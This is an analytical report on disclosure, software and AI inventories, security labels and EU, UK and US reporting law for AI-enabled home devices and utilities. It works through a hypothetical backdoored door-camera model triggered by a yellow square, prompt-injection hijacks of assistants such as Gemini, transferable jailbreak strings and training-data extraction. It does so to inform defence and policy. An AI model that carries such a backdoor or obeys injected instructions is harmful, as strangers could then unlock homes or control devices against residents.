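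Some of the July practices matter more for AI than for most software. CISA wants a new inventory with every version, covering components within components at every level. If a component isn't listed, a recipient should be able to conclude that a new flaw in it does not affect her. Whoever writes the inventory must also mark any missing entry as either unknown or withheld. This matters a lot to a buyer, because not knowing where training data came from is a different problem from refusing to disclose it.

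The two lists don't fully match. CISA asks for one producer per component, while the G7 agencies allow several for a model, since one firm may train it and another fine-tune it. CISA also lets authors leave out files that aren't code, although they may include configuration files that matter for security. A supplier could therefore omit the system prompt and still follow CISA's guidance.

### An inventory for a hallway camera

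Imagine that a company called Larkfield sells a hallway camera. It describes visitors in words, such as "a courier is at the door", and unlocks the door for people it recognises. Larkfield did not train the model. Orrin Labs built a general one, and a contractor called Tessel adapted it to doorways. A much shortened inventory might look like this:

| Group | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Written and signed by Larkfield on 3 November 2026, after the build |
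| System | Hallway Camera 5.2: one model, a phone app and cloud storage. Video stays on the camera, descriptions go to the cloud, and unlock commands go to the door |
| Model | DoorScene 2.1, with 3 billion parameters. Producers: Orrin Labs and Tessel. Derived from SceneBase 4. Hash (SHA-256): 7c1e…a90f |
| Datasets | Fine-tuning: 40,000 doorway clips bought by Tessel. Original training data: unknown |
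| Infrastructure | Runtime library 1.9; link to the hardware list |
| Security | Encrypted video and signed updates; no certification; link to Larkfield's page of known flaws |
| Performance | Uptime 99.7%; results of tests against tampering: withheld |

A landlord considering buying 200 of these cameras can already tell from the gaps in Larkfield's disclosure that the company doesn't know what SceneBase 4 was trained on and that it is withholding test results. Before signing, he can ask for the results or ask why the model needs to control the lock at all.

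### When the model proves compromised

In January, researchers announce that DoorScene 2.1 contains a backdoor. Anyone who wears a yellow square on their jacket looks to the model like a member of the household. Larkfield can now use its records in five steps:

1. It searches all its inventories for the model's name and hash, and finds DoorScene 2.1 in version 5.2 of the camera but not in its doorbell.
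2. It sees from the data flow that the model's output reaches the lock, so it disables automatic unlocking the same day.
3. It looks up which homes have version 5.2. The inventory can't show this, because it describes a version of the product and not any particular camera, so Larkfield needs a separate record of updates.
4. It finds an earlier version of the camera with DoorScene 2.0, has someone check that the older model is clean, and sends it to the affected homes.
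5. It tells those customers what happened and asks them to check who came in.

If Larkfield has sold 300,000 cameras and knows from its records which 40,000 have version 5.2, it can warn only the owners of those cameras. Without records it would have to warn everybody. About 87% of the warnings would go to people whose cameras were fine, and some of those people would pay less attention to the next warning.

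The search by hash works only if the backdoor entered at the last stage. If it was already in SceneBase 4, a search for SceneBase 4's hash would find nothing at Larkfield, because fine-tuning changes the parameters and any change to the parameters changes the hash. The words "derived from SceneBase 4" would then be the only link between the camera and the news of the backdoor. The G7 agencies ask for this lineage within the model's description, and it may be the most valuable entry in the inventory.

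Before the researchers' announcement, though, the inventory would have looked the same with or without the backdoor. The hash would match even if Tessel had planted the trigger itself. The inventory also can't show whether a burglar has ever worn a yellow square. Someone would have to check the logs for that. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group writes that an inventory is not enough, and that firms must connect it to tools that scan for known flaws and to the notices that announce new ones.

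This gives uneven support to premise 3, that opacity makes attacks harder to prevent, notice and repair. A missing inventory clearly delays repair. It also makes prevention a little harder, since a buyer can't avoid a model with a known flaw without knowing that a product contains it, but it has almost no effect on whether anybody notices an attack.

### Labels for shoppers

Few shoppers will read an inventory before buying a camera, but more might look at a label. The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for connected home products. MeriTalk's *FCC Jumpstarts Effort to Find Cyber Trust Mark Administrators* lists security cameras, baby monitors and garage door openers among the products covered. A shopper would scan a QR code beside the mark to learn, for instance, how long the maker promises security updates.

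She can't do so yet. The Biden administration announced the programme in July 2023, and its rules took effect in August 2024. Legal 500's *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) reports that UL, the testing company chosen to lead it, withdrew in December 2025, partly because the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) worried about its ties to China. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) announced a replacement in April. On 27 October the FCC asked for comments on the label's design and how to police it. Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge, wants labels on products in 2027.

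The FCC proposes that makers renew their certification every three years. It is considering more frequent checks for baby monitors, home cameras and children's products, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), which gives 23 December as the deadline for comments. Three years is a long time for an AI product, since a supplier that changed its model once a month would make 36 changes between renewals. However, the FCC also proposes spot checks on products already in the shops, and extra checks after a reported attack.

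Another proposal would have makers state on the label whether they keep a hardware and software bill of materials. A "yes" would suggest that the maker knows what is in the camera, although shoppers would not see the list itself.

The programme's definitions don't depend on whether a product contains AI. Larkfield's camera would qualify like any other camera, and its phone app and cloud service would count as parts of it. But the definition excludes third-party components outside the maker's control. If Larkfield rented its model from another firm's server instead of installing it, it could argue that the label didn't cover the model. The technical standards, which are still to come, could close this gap.

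Singapore has run its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme since 2020. The scheme has four levels, from basics such as unique passwords and software updates up to penetration tests by an independent laboratory. Wi-Fi routers must reach at least the lowest level to be sold there. Hubert Han, of Singapore's embassy in Washington, says in Broadband Breakfast's *Officials and Executives Discuss Cyber Labels, Agentic AI, and Resilience* (2026) that the scheme sets baseline requirements without prescribing how to design the product. The original four levels cover the device and its software, and none tests whether a stranger's message can make an AI assistant misbehave.

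At least one label is specifically for AI products. In October 2026 the engineers' association IEEE certified a platform from a Greek research centre, the first product certified under its programme for children's AI. The IEEE Standards Association's *Responsible AI for Children* describes independent tests of privacy protections, age-appropriate content and children's rights, and requires makers to keep demonstrating compliance as the product changes. That last requirement suits AI better than a three-year renewal. But the programme is about safety and ethics, so a smart toy could pass and still obey instructions hidden in a web page.

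### Whether buyers use them

People seem to understand security labels, at least in experiments. In an online study, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2021) showed 1,371 people individual statements from a proposed label for connected devices. Participants generally saw more risk where the label's designers meant them to, for example in a device whose maker sold users' data. Their willingness to buy did not always match the risk they saw, sometimes because the safer option sounded like more trouble to use.

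What people say they would buy is weak evidence, so Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) ran another study in which 180 participants had a financial incentive to state their real preferences. Participants were willing to pay significantly more for devices with better security and privacy. They placed the least value on multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in two ways, because they found it a nuisance. Yet it protects against stolen passwords, which are among the most common ways attackers get into a home. The wall panel in the strong assistant is a similar nuisance.

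Both studies showed people the label and asked them about it, whereas in a shop the price and the picture on the box also compete for a buyer's attention. Neither study tested statements about AI, so they can't show whether a buyer would understand "the model that reads your messages can't open the window", let alone pay for that protection.

Makers may also decide that the mark isn't worth the legal risk. Legal 500 points out that the FCC has given participants no protection from lawsuits, so if a firm uses the mark to advertise its security, a customer could cite it in a lawsuit after a break-in.

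### What an attacker could learn

The objection to all this is that every disclosure also informs attackers. Larkfield's inventory names the model, so an attacker can obtain a copy and practice attacks on it. The inventory also lists the version of the runtime library, which may have a known flaw. A change notice may reveal the weakness the update fixes, and an incident report may describe a method that worked.

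How much disclosure helps an attacker depends on what he could find out anyway. Suppose Larkfield kept its model secret and an attacker bought one of the cameras. If 20 models were plausible and each took half an hour to test, he would identify the right one after an average of 10.5 attempts, or a little over five hours. The result would apply to all 300,000 cameras. Secrecy about a mass-market product would therefore delay an attacker by only a few hours, while honest customers would lack the information for as long as they owned the product.

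Disclosure is riskier for a waterworks, because an attacker can't buy a copy of the plant to study. An inventory of the plant's controllers and models could save the attacker months of exploring its network and risking discovery each day. This is a good reason for a vendor to share its inventory with the waterworks, as the nine agencies urge, rather than publish it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers settled a similar argument long ago. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs listed what an army should require of a cipher, including that it must remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key should be secret, because an army can change a key overnight, but developing a new cipher takes years. Modern encryption follows this principle. Its methods are public, and people trust them because experts have tried and failed to break them.

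Some parts of an AI system meet Kerckhoffs's standard, which means they stay secure even if an attacker knows how they work. For example, an attacker gains nothing from reading that the heater cuts out at 24°C, or that the window opens only after someone taps the wall panel. The rules in CaMeL's interpreter can also be public.

An AI model can't meet the standard that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public, because it has no key. A supplier can replace a leaked password, but if attackers obtain a model's parameters, they can keep searching them for weaknesses until the supplier trains or buys another model. Zou and colleagues (2023) showed that models kept secret by their makers are also at risk. They used published models to find strings of odd characters that made the models comply with harmful requests, and many of the same strings worked on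 ChatGPT and other closed products. Keeping a model secret therefore gives less protection when similar models are public.

Secrecy helped a little in Nasr and colleagues' study of twelve defences. Attackers who didn't know how MELON's hidden check worked succeeded about a fifth less often than those who did, but their attacks still worked three times out of four. A supplier might reasonably keep such a check secret as an extra obstacle, but it would be foolish to depend on that secrecy.

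Kerckhoffs's principle is also advice to designers, not a duty to publish. Larkfield can follow it by assuming that attackers know how the camera works, and still keep its test results private.

### A weakness nobody can patch

Publishing a flaw in ordinary software is dangerous only until the supplier repairs it. Suppose attackers hit 10 homes a week while few people know of a flaw, and 40 a week once the supplier announces it. If the announcement cuts the repair time from 30 weeks to four, there are 160 attacks instead of 300, so the supplier was right to announce it.

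If nobody can repair the flaw, the announcement raises attacks from 10 to 40 a week indefinitely, so it does good only if customers protect themselves. Three-quarters of the exposed homes would have to disconnect the window to bring attacks back to 10 a week, and few warnings about household gadgets get that large a response.

Prompt injection looks like a flaw of this kind. A supplier can block one malicious message, but others will work. Memorised training data can pose a similar problem. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, and after a while it began to produce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. They argued afterwards that making the model refuse to repeat words would block only this attack and leave the weakness in place, since the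 model would still have memorised the passages and somebody might find another way to get them out.

But the calculation does not distinguish a warning from instructions for an attack, and a supplier can publish the first without the second. The warning "A stranger's message may be able to open your window" gives attackers no information they haven't had since 2025, so it should hardly increase the number of attacks, and a resident can act on it. The exact text that gets past this month's filter is useful mainly to attackers and to people who build filters. There is a strong case for withholding that text, but suppliers sometimes use the same argument to justify withholding the warning.

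### Who should get to see what

Disclosure to customers or to a regulator avoids some of the risk, and each audience has its own drawback.

| Audience | Advantage | Drawback | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The resident can find it, and independent experts can check it | Attackers and competitors read it too | Presence of AI, its powers, major changes, warnings about unresolved threats |
| Customers only | Operators can search for flawed components | For a mass-market product, anyone can become a customer | Full inventories, detailed change notices |
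| Regulator only | Suppliers can reveal trade secrets and working attacks | The resident learns nothing unless the regulator acts | Details of incidents, results of security tests |

Sharing an inventory only with customers makes most sense when the supplier has few customers and knows them. CISA accepts that suppliers may restrict who sees an inventory, but the restrictions should not stop authorised recipients from loading it into their own security tools. If the heating company can view the list on a supplier's web page but cannot search it, the list is of little use when a model is found to be compromised.

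US regulators have tried two approaches. The Food and Drug Administration requires an inventory from firms that want to sell connected medical devices, and may refuse an application if the inventory is deficient, according to Morgan Lewis. The Commerce Department planned a similar requirement to keep Chinese and Russian components out of the parts that connect cars to outside networks, but dropped it after companies objected that the information was sensitive. Firms now certify that they have checked their suppliers, and hand over the evidence if the department asks.

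The companies had a point, because a government archive with the inventory of every car would be an excellent target for a spy. Keeping the records at the firms avoids that risk, but when a shared component fails, the regulator has to write to each firm to find out who is affected instead of searching its own files.

A regulator can't disconnect the resident's window, however well informed the regulator is. The resident herself needs only a small part of what the supplier knows, and nearly all of that part is safe to publish.

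### Reporting flaws in AI

Outsiders often find a flaw before the supplier does. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the supplier privately, allows time for a repair (often 90 days), and then publishes the finding. The two Gemini studies followed this pattern and show that it can work for AI, although users did not learn of the notification flaw until months after the repair.

AI makes coordination harder. A flaw in one model may exist in many others, as with Zou and colleagues' strings, so the finder has to decide which of dozens of companies to tell, and each additional one makes a leak more likely. It is also hard to agree when a flaw is fixed, because a supplier that retrains its model can show only that an attack now succeeds less often, whereas a programmer who adds a missing permission check can show that it is there.

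Some companies have not wanted outsiders to report some problems with their models. When OpenAI began paying outsiders for reports of security flaws in April 2023, it excluded problems with what its models wrote. This has begun to change. The next year, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for techniques that reliably got round its models' safeguards. But companies offer rewards only for particular kinds of flaws, and a researcher who looks for others may be breaking the supplier's terms of use.

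*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, a promise from companies not to punish researchers who test in good faith, and a central body that would pass each report to every developer it might concern. The central body would help most with flaws that several developers share. Larkfield and most AI researchers don't know of each other, but through the central body Larkfield could learn about a backdoor in SceneBase 4 on the same day as Orrin Labs.

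Nobody has yet shown by measurement that coordinated disclosure reduces attacks on AI systems. The two Gemini cases were successes, but both involved one large company with a big security team. Azdoufal took the DJI flaw to The Verge instead, and DJI patched that one too.

### How much developers disclose now

The best measure of developers' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score large AI companies out of 100. The average rose to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

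The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall does not mean that every firm became more secretive. The range of scores is more informative. IBM's score shows that a company can reveal nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although its customers are mostly other businesses, which ask for documents and have lawyers to read them. Much of the index has no bearing on security, and it counts disclosures without testing whether they are true.

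Smaller developers also disclose unevenly. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards, the short descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face. Most of the popular models had one. Developers usually filled in the section on training, but were much less likely to fill in those on limitations and evaluation, where a buyer might look for problems.

In the 2025 index, companies were especially secretive about their training data. This limits what an inventory can include, because a camera maker can only pass on what it learns from its own suppliers. Ten of the G7's 50 elements concern datasets. Unless the large developers become more open, many suppliers who fill in those ten honestly will have to write "unknown", as Larkfield did.

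## What the law requires suppliers to report and explain

Larkfield, the imaginary camera maker, could write "withheld" beside its test results because the G7's list of elements is voluntary. Legal duties cover less information than that list, but a supplier that ignores them risks a fine. The newest is an EU duty that took effect on 11 September 2026, which gives manufacturers 24 hours to warn the authorities once they learn that somebody is exploiting a flaw in one of their products. Most of the EU's other duties on the security of AI products start in December 2027 or later, and British and American law requires less.

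### Products under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* gives baby monitors, smartwatches and apps as examples. The resident's heater, its app and a waterworks' pump controller would all qualify if sold in the EU, wherever their makers are based. Separate laws cover certain medical devices and cars.

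The definition doesn't depend on whether a product contains AI. But the Act names "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" in a list of important products, along with smart door locks, security cameras and operating systems. Products on this list will need a stricter assessment before sale.

A server counts as part of the product if the manufacturer designed its software, or had somebody design it, and the product could not perform one of its functions without the server. This includes a model that the assistant's supplier built and runs on its own servers. Standalone cloud services generally stay outside the Act, according to Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect*. The position is less clear when a supplier rents a model. If Larkfield's camera sent its pictures to another firm's general-purpose model, Larkfield could argue that nobody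 had designed the model on its behalf. The Act would then cover the camera, but perhaps not the model that identifies who is at the door.

Larkfield would still have to exercise due diligence when building other firms' components into the camera. The guide *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, adds that a manufacturer must report an exploited flaw in such a component once it confirms that the flaw affects its own product.

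The manufacturer is whoever markets the product under its own name, even if another firm made it. Jones points out in *Cyber resilience reporting* that this includes an installer that rebrands another firm's equipment. A heating company that puts its logo on a licensed assistant therefore takes on the manufacturer's duties, although it may know very little about what the assistant contains.

### When the 24 hours begin

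Suppliers must report two kinds of event. The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. The second is a severe incident, which harms or could harm the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's network. A break-in to a supplier's update server would probably count as a severe incident.

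| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, with the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what users can do | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, with a first assessment |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within a month of the notification |

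The European Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 explains when a manufacturer becomes "aware" of an exploited flaw. According to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*, the manufacturer must assess any sign of an attack immediately, and the reporting deadlines run from the moment that assessment makes it sufficiently certain that somebody is exploiting a flaw in the product. Suppose a customer complains at 9 am on Monday and the engineers become sufficiently certain at 3 pm. The early warning is due by 3 pm on Tuesday and the notification by 3 pm on Thursday. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that the reporting platform has no field yet for the moment when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw, so an authority that suspects a late report will have to rely largely on the manufacturer's own records.

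The manufacturer files its reports on a website run by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. The reports go to ENISA and to a national incident response team, usually in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its security decisions. That team passes them to its counterparts wherever the product is sold.

The manufacturer must also inform the affected users, and where appropriate all users, of the problem and anything they can do about it. If it doesn't do so in time, the response teams may tell them instead. Mondaq reports that manufacturers may leave out technical details that would help attackers, so the resident should get a warning without the text of the malicious message.

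These duties also apply to products sold years ago. In Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn't stop for weekends* (2026), Aurimas Bakas, who runs the firm Copla, worries about software that a customer installed in 2021 and never updated. A manufacturer can't warn customers if it doesn't know they still use an old version.

### The duties that start in December 2027

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. From then on, products must go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities, with secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Products already on the market before that date will be exempt from the design rules unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

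The Act also requires a software bill of materials, but the resident can see it only if the manufacturer decides to let her. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can demand the bill of materials when they need it to check compliance. They can also collect bills of materials for a whole category of products to study how much Europe depends on particular components, but they must anonymize and aggregate any results they share.

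The inventory has to cover only "the top-level dependencies", meaning the components that the product uses directly. Larkfield would have to list DoorScene 2.1, the model in its camera, but could leave out SceneBase 4, the model that DoorScene was derived from. If researchers then found a backdoor in SceneBase 4, a search of inventories that met only the legal minimum would miss the camera. The Act also defines the inventory as a record of software components, so it is unclear whether training data or a system prompt belongs in it. The Commission can settle this by specifying the inventory's format and contents.

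### Four duties in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI from 2024, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, so a model that controls a waterworks' chlorine dose would probably qualify. A system that only detects intruders would not, because the Act's preamble excludes components meant solely for cyber security. An ordinary voice assistant is not on the list of high-risk uses either.

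An amending law known as the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as the waterworks' model, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that already need a safety assessment under other EU laws.

| Article | What the supplier must do | Who gets the information | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
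| 13 | Provide instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, tested level of cyber security and known risks | The operator, which the Act calls the deployer | With the high-risk rules |
| 15 | Make the system resist attempts to change its behaviour, including data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes | Nobody directly | With the high-risk rules |
| 50 | Make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious | The person using it | 2 August 2026 |
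| 73 | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | The national authority | In practice, with the high-risk rules |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the attacks that matter most here, but it requires only an "appropriate" level of cyber security and doesn't specify what level is enough. Article 50 helps people know when AI is present, but only if they deal with it directly. For example, a heater could use a model to plan its schedule without its owner being told.

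The threshold for an Article 73 report is high. A serious incident has to involve death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. Suppliers have a shorter deadline of two days to report such a disruption. But if tampering cut off a town's water for an afternoon, the supplier could argue that the disruption was reversible.

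The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. The right covers most of the listed high-risk uses, but not critical infrastructure. It wouldn't help a resident find out why her assistant opened a window.

### How compliance with one Act counts under the other

Under Article 12 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI product that meets that Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cyber security part of the AI Act's Article 15. This applies only if the supplier's declaration of conformity shows that the product reaches the level Article 15 requires. Because the essential requirements don't mention data poisoning, this condition prevents a supplier from relying on encryption and good passwords alone. The supplier must still prove the product's accuracy and robustness under the AI Act.

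Complying with the AI Act doesn't satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act, because Article 12 works only in the other direction. As a rule, the product goes through the AI Act's assessment, which covers both sets of security requirements. For some important products, such as security cameras, the AI Act might let the supplier assess itself while the Cyber Resilience Act requires an outside assessor. The supplier must then follow the stricter procedure for cyber security.

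### Britain and the United States

The UK's rules for connected consumer products have applied since 29 April 2024. They ban universal default passwords, the weakness that Mirai exploited, and require makers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. The law doesn't say how long that period must be. It also doesn't require a maker to report attacks or to tell buyers that a product contains AI.

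British operators of essential services, such as water companies, already have to report serious incidents to their regulators within 72 hours. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would also require an initial notice within 24 hours and extend the rules to data centres and to firms that manage other companies' computers. Jones notes that the bill is still before the House of Lords.

The United States has no general federal law on the security of connected products. It has the voluntary Cyber Trust Mark, separate rules for medical devices and connected cars, and some state laws. California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since 2020, and a maker can often comply by giving each device its own password.

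A 2022 US law will require critical infrastructure operators to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later delayed the final version until at least May 2026. The proposal excluded water systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer, which make up most of the country's 50,000 systems. Federal orders already require major pipeline operators to report incidents within 24 hours, and listed companies must already tell investors about a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

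### Testing the law on the Gemini flaw

SafeBreach told Google in August 2025 that attackers could hijack Gemini through notifications, more than a year before the European reporting duty began. If it had told Google in October 2026 instead, the Cyber Resilience Act would have applied to Gemini on Android, because Google markets the software under its own name and designed the servers that help run it.

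The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A product that follows a harmful message from a stranger has such a weakness, and the message is the attack that exploits it. A lawyer for Google might argue that the product had no vulnerability, because Gemini did what language models do and the harmful part was the message. But under the essential requirements, manufacturers must also protect commands against manipulation that the user has not authorised. Google itself works with outside researchers on prompt injection through its AI Vulnerability Reward Program, though the programme's name doesn't decide the legal question.

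This reading may be too broad. If every model's general tendency to follow injected instructions is a known exploitable vulnerability, no assistant built on a language model could lawfully go on sale after December 2027. No court has ruled on this, but authorities are more likely to treat a specific bypass as the vulnerability, such as the hidden question that Yair made Gemini output. They would then treat the general tendency as a risk that the manufacturer must assess and reduce.

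Google would still not have had to report the flaw, because nobody is known to have exploited it. A demonstration with the researchers' own equipment is unlikely to count as a severe incident either. The Act lets manufacturers and researchers report such flaws voluntarily, but ENISA's platform won't accept voluntary reports until a later phase, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

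The Act wouldn't have required Google to tell its users either, because the duty to inform them applies to the same two kinds of event as the duty to report. The AI Act wouldn't have helped, because Gemini's users already knew they were talking to an AI and nobody had suffered serious harm.

After 11 December 2027, once a security update is available for a product that the new rules cover, its manufacturer will have to publish a description of the vulnerability the update fixes, how severe it is and what users can do. Manufacturers may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update. Gemini's users had nothing to install, so that reason for delay would not have applied. Under the 2027 rules, the public might therefore have learned of the flaw more than six months before SafeBreach published it. A supplier could object that a better classifier on its own servers isn't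 an update it has "made available". That reading would exempt many of AI suppliers' repairs, and it seems unlikely to be accepted.

If a burglar had used the flaw, Google would have had to report it and inform the affected users, but only after finding reliable evidence, and the conversation record would have shown the victim saying yes. A supplier with poor logs may never become aware of an attack, in which case the 24-hour deadline for reporting it never starts. The requirement to record relevant activity begins only in December 2027, and users will be able to opt out of the recording. This supports premise 3, that opacity makes attacks harder to notice and repair, because the law can't reveal attacks that the supplier doesn't know about either.

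### Testing the law on an overnight model change

Suppose the assistant's supplier replaces the model overnight, and the new model no longer asks before opening the window. The supplier does not have to report this change, because nobody has attacked anything.

From December 2027, the supplier will have to decide whether the change is a "substantial modification", meaning one that affects the product's compliance with the essential requirements or alters its intended purpose. If it is, the law treats the assistant as a new product and the supplier must assess it again. Dropping the confirmation would arguably qualify, because it makes unauthorised commands easier. The supplier makes the first judgement, and with a language model it has to test how the new model behaves, because reading the list of changes isn't enough. The Act doesn't require the supplier to tell the resident about the change,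 but if an outside body certified the assistant's design, the supplier must tell that body about any change that may affect compliance.

The Act also requires security updates to be delivered separately from new features where this is technically feasible. That works for ordinary software, where a programmer can repair one faulty check and leave the rest alone. Retraining a model may make it better at resisting injected instructions but also change its behaviour in many other ways, and the supplier can't deliver the security improvement without the other changes.

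Consumer law may help the resident more. Under a 2019 EU directive on digital content, a supplier that changes a digital service beyond what is needed to keep it as agreed must have a valid reason in the contract and tell the customer clearly. If the change makes the service significantly worse for her, the supplier must tell her in advance and she may cancel. The supplier could argue that fewer questions make the assistant more convenient. The directive also may not apply to a model that came inside the heater, because it mainly covers services and software that people get separately.

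An operator of high-risk AI will be only a little better off. Article 13 of the AI Act requires suppliers to describe, in the instructions, the changes they had planned when they first assessed the system. A waterworks that wants notice of any other change will have to require it in its contract with the supplier.

### The case against more reports

Manufacturers complain that reporting takes time away from fixing flaws. Jones, who works for the security firm Tanium, writes that the engineers who draft the 24-hour notice are often the same ones trying to fix the flaw. Help Net Security points out that ENISA's platform can't yet receive reports automatically, so someone has to enter each one in a web form.

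A supplier can also have to file several reports about one attack. If a thief used a flaw in an assistant to steal residents' messages, the supplier would have to report the flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act and might also have to report the stolen data to a data protection authority. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the new duty adds to the old ones. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several EU laws, which would spare suppliers from entering some of the same information twice.

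The objection about duplication is fair, but the one about time is weaker. An early warning needs to contain little more than the fact of the attack and the countries where the product is sold. Bakas says a manufacturer must be able to send one on any day of the year. But according to Mondaq, the Commission doesn't require weekend staffing, and the reporting period doesn't begin while a complaint received out of hours goes unnoticed. This is easier on small firms, but it may give an attacker who strikes on a Friday evening an extra weekend before the attack is reported.

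The July guidance also addressed some of the industry's objections to the rules for 2027. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed changes that make routine security fixes less likely to create disproportionate paperwork. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that a substantial modification doesn't automatically restart the period during which a manufacturer must support a product.

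### Governments with a list of open holes

Security researchers objected for a different reason. In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, more than 50 experts signed an open letter against the 24-hour rule. They warned that it would give dozens of government agencies a running list of unrepaired flaws. Spies might use the list, thieves might steal it, and researchers might become less willing to tell manufacturers what they find.

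A report on a product sold throughout the EU can reach 27 national teams as well as ENISA. If each of these 28 bodies had, for illustration, an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99²⁸, or about 25%. The risks are not really independent, because all the reports pass through one platform, and a break-in there could expose every report at once.

The final Act partly answers the objection. Manufacturers have to describe only the general nature of the flaw in the first 72 hours, so their reports needn't contain a working attack. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page explains that a national team may delay forwarding a report for justified security reasons, and the Commission adopted detailed rules for such delays in December 2025. In the most sensitive cases, even ENISA gets only an outline at first. Information about flaws with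 no fix is supposed to be shared only with people who need it. But the Act's articles on reporting don't forbid an intelligence service from using what it learns.

Attackers are already using every exploited flaw on the list, so secrecy protects users less than it would if only the finder knew about the flaw. The response teams can warn people or look for other victims. The researchers' objection would be much stronger against a duty to report flaws like Gemini's, which no criminal was known to have found. This is a good reason for the law to exclude such flaws from compulsory reporting.

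### What consumers don't get

During the negotiations, BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argued for independent assessment of consumer products such as smart home devices. The final Act lists assistants, smart locks, connected toys and baby monitors as important products, but makers can still assess these products themselves if they follow official European standards in full. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU had not yet formally listed any such standard by late July 2026.

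The two test cases show other gaps. The resident has no right to see the inventory or to hear about a flaw before somebody exploits it, and neither Act gives her a right to hear about a change of model. The instructions may help her, though. From December 2027, they must describe any known or foreseeable circumstance that may lead to significant cyber security risks. A warning that a stranger's message might control the assistant would fit that description well. But under the Act a risk is significant only if an incident is highly likely and could do severe harm, and suppliers will say that prompt injection is still rare in homes.

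A warning is useful only if somebody acts on it, and professionals can be slow to act. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an ENISA survey in which 45% of firms that manage other organisations' IT services took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems.

### No figures yet

Public accounts from the first two months of compulsory reporting give no figure for the reports manufacturers have filed and mention no fines. The Act gives ENISA until September 2028 for its first report on trends, which will go to a group of national officials. ENISA will also include relevant findings in its regular reports on cyber security in the EU. It publishes individual vulnerabilities in a European database after a fix exists, but only with the manufacturer's agreement, so counting the entries would give too low a total.

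National market surveillance authorities enforce the reporting duty. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It is doubtful whether an authority could fine a manufacturer for a late report before 11 December 2027, because the article that creates the fines isn't among the parts of the Act that took effect early. Law firms nevertheless describe the fines as a current risk.
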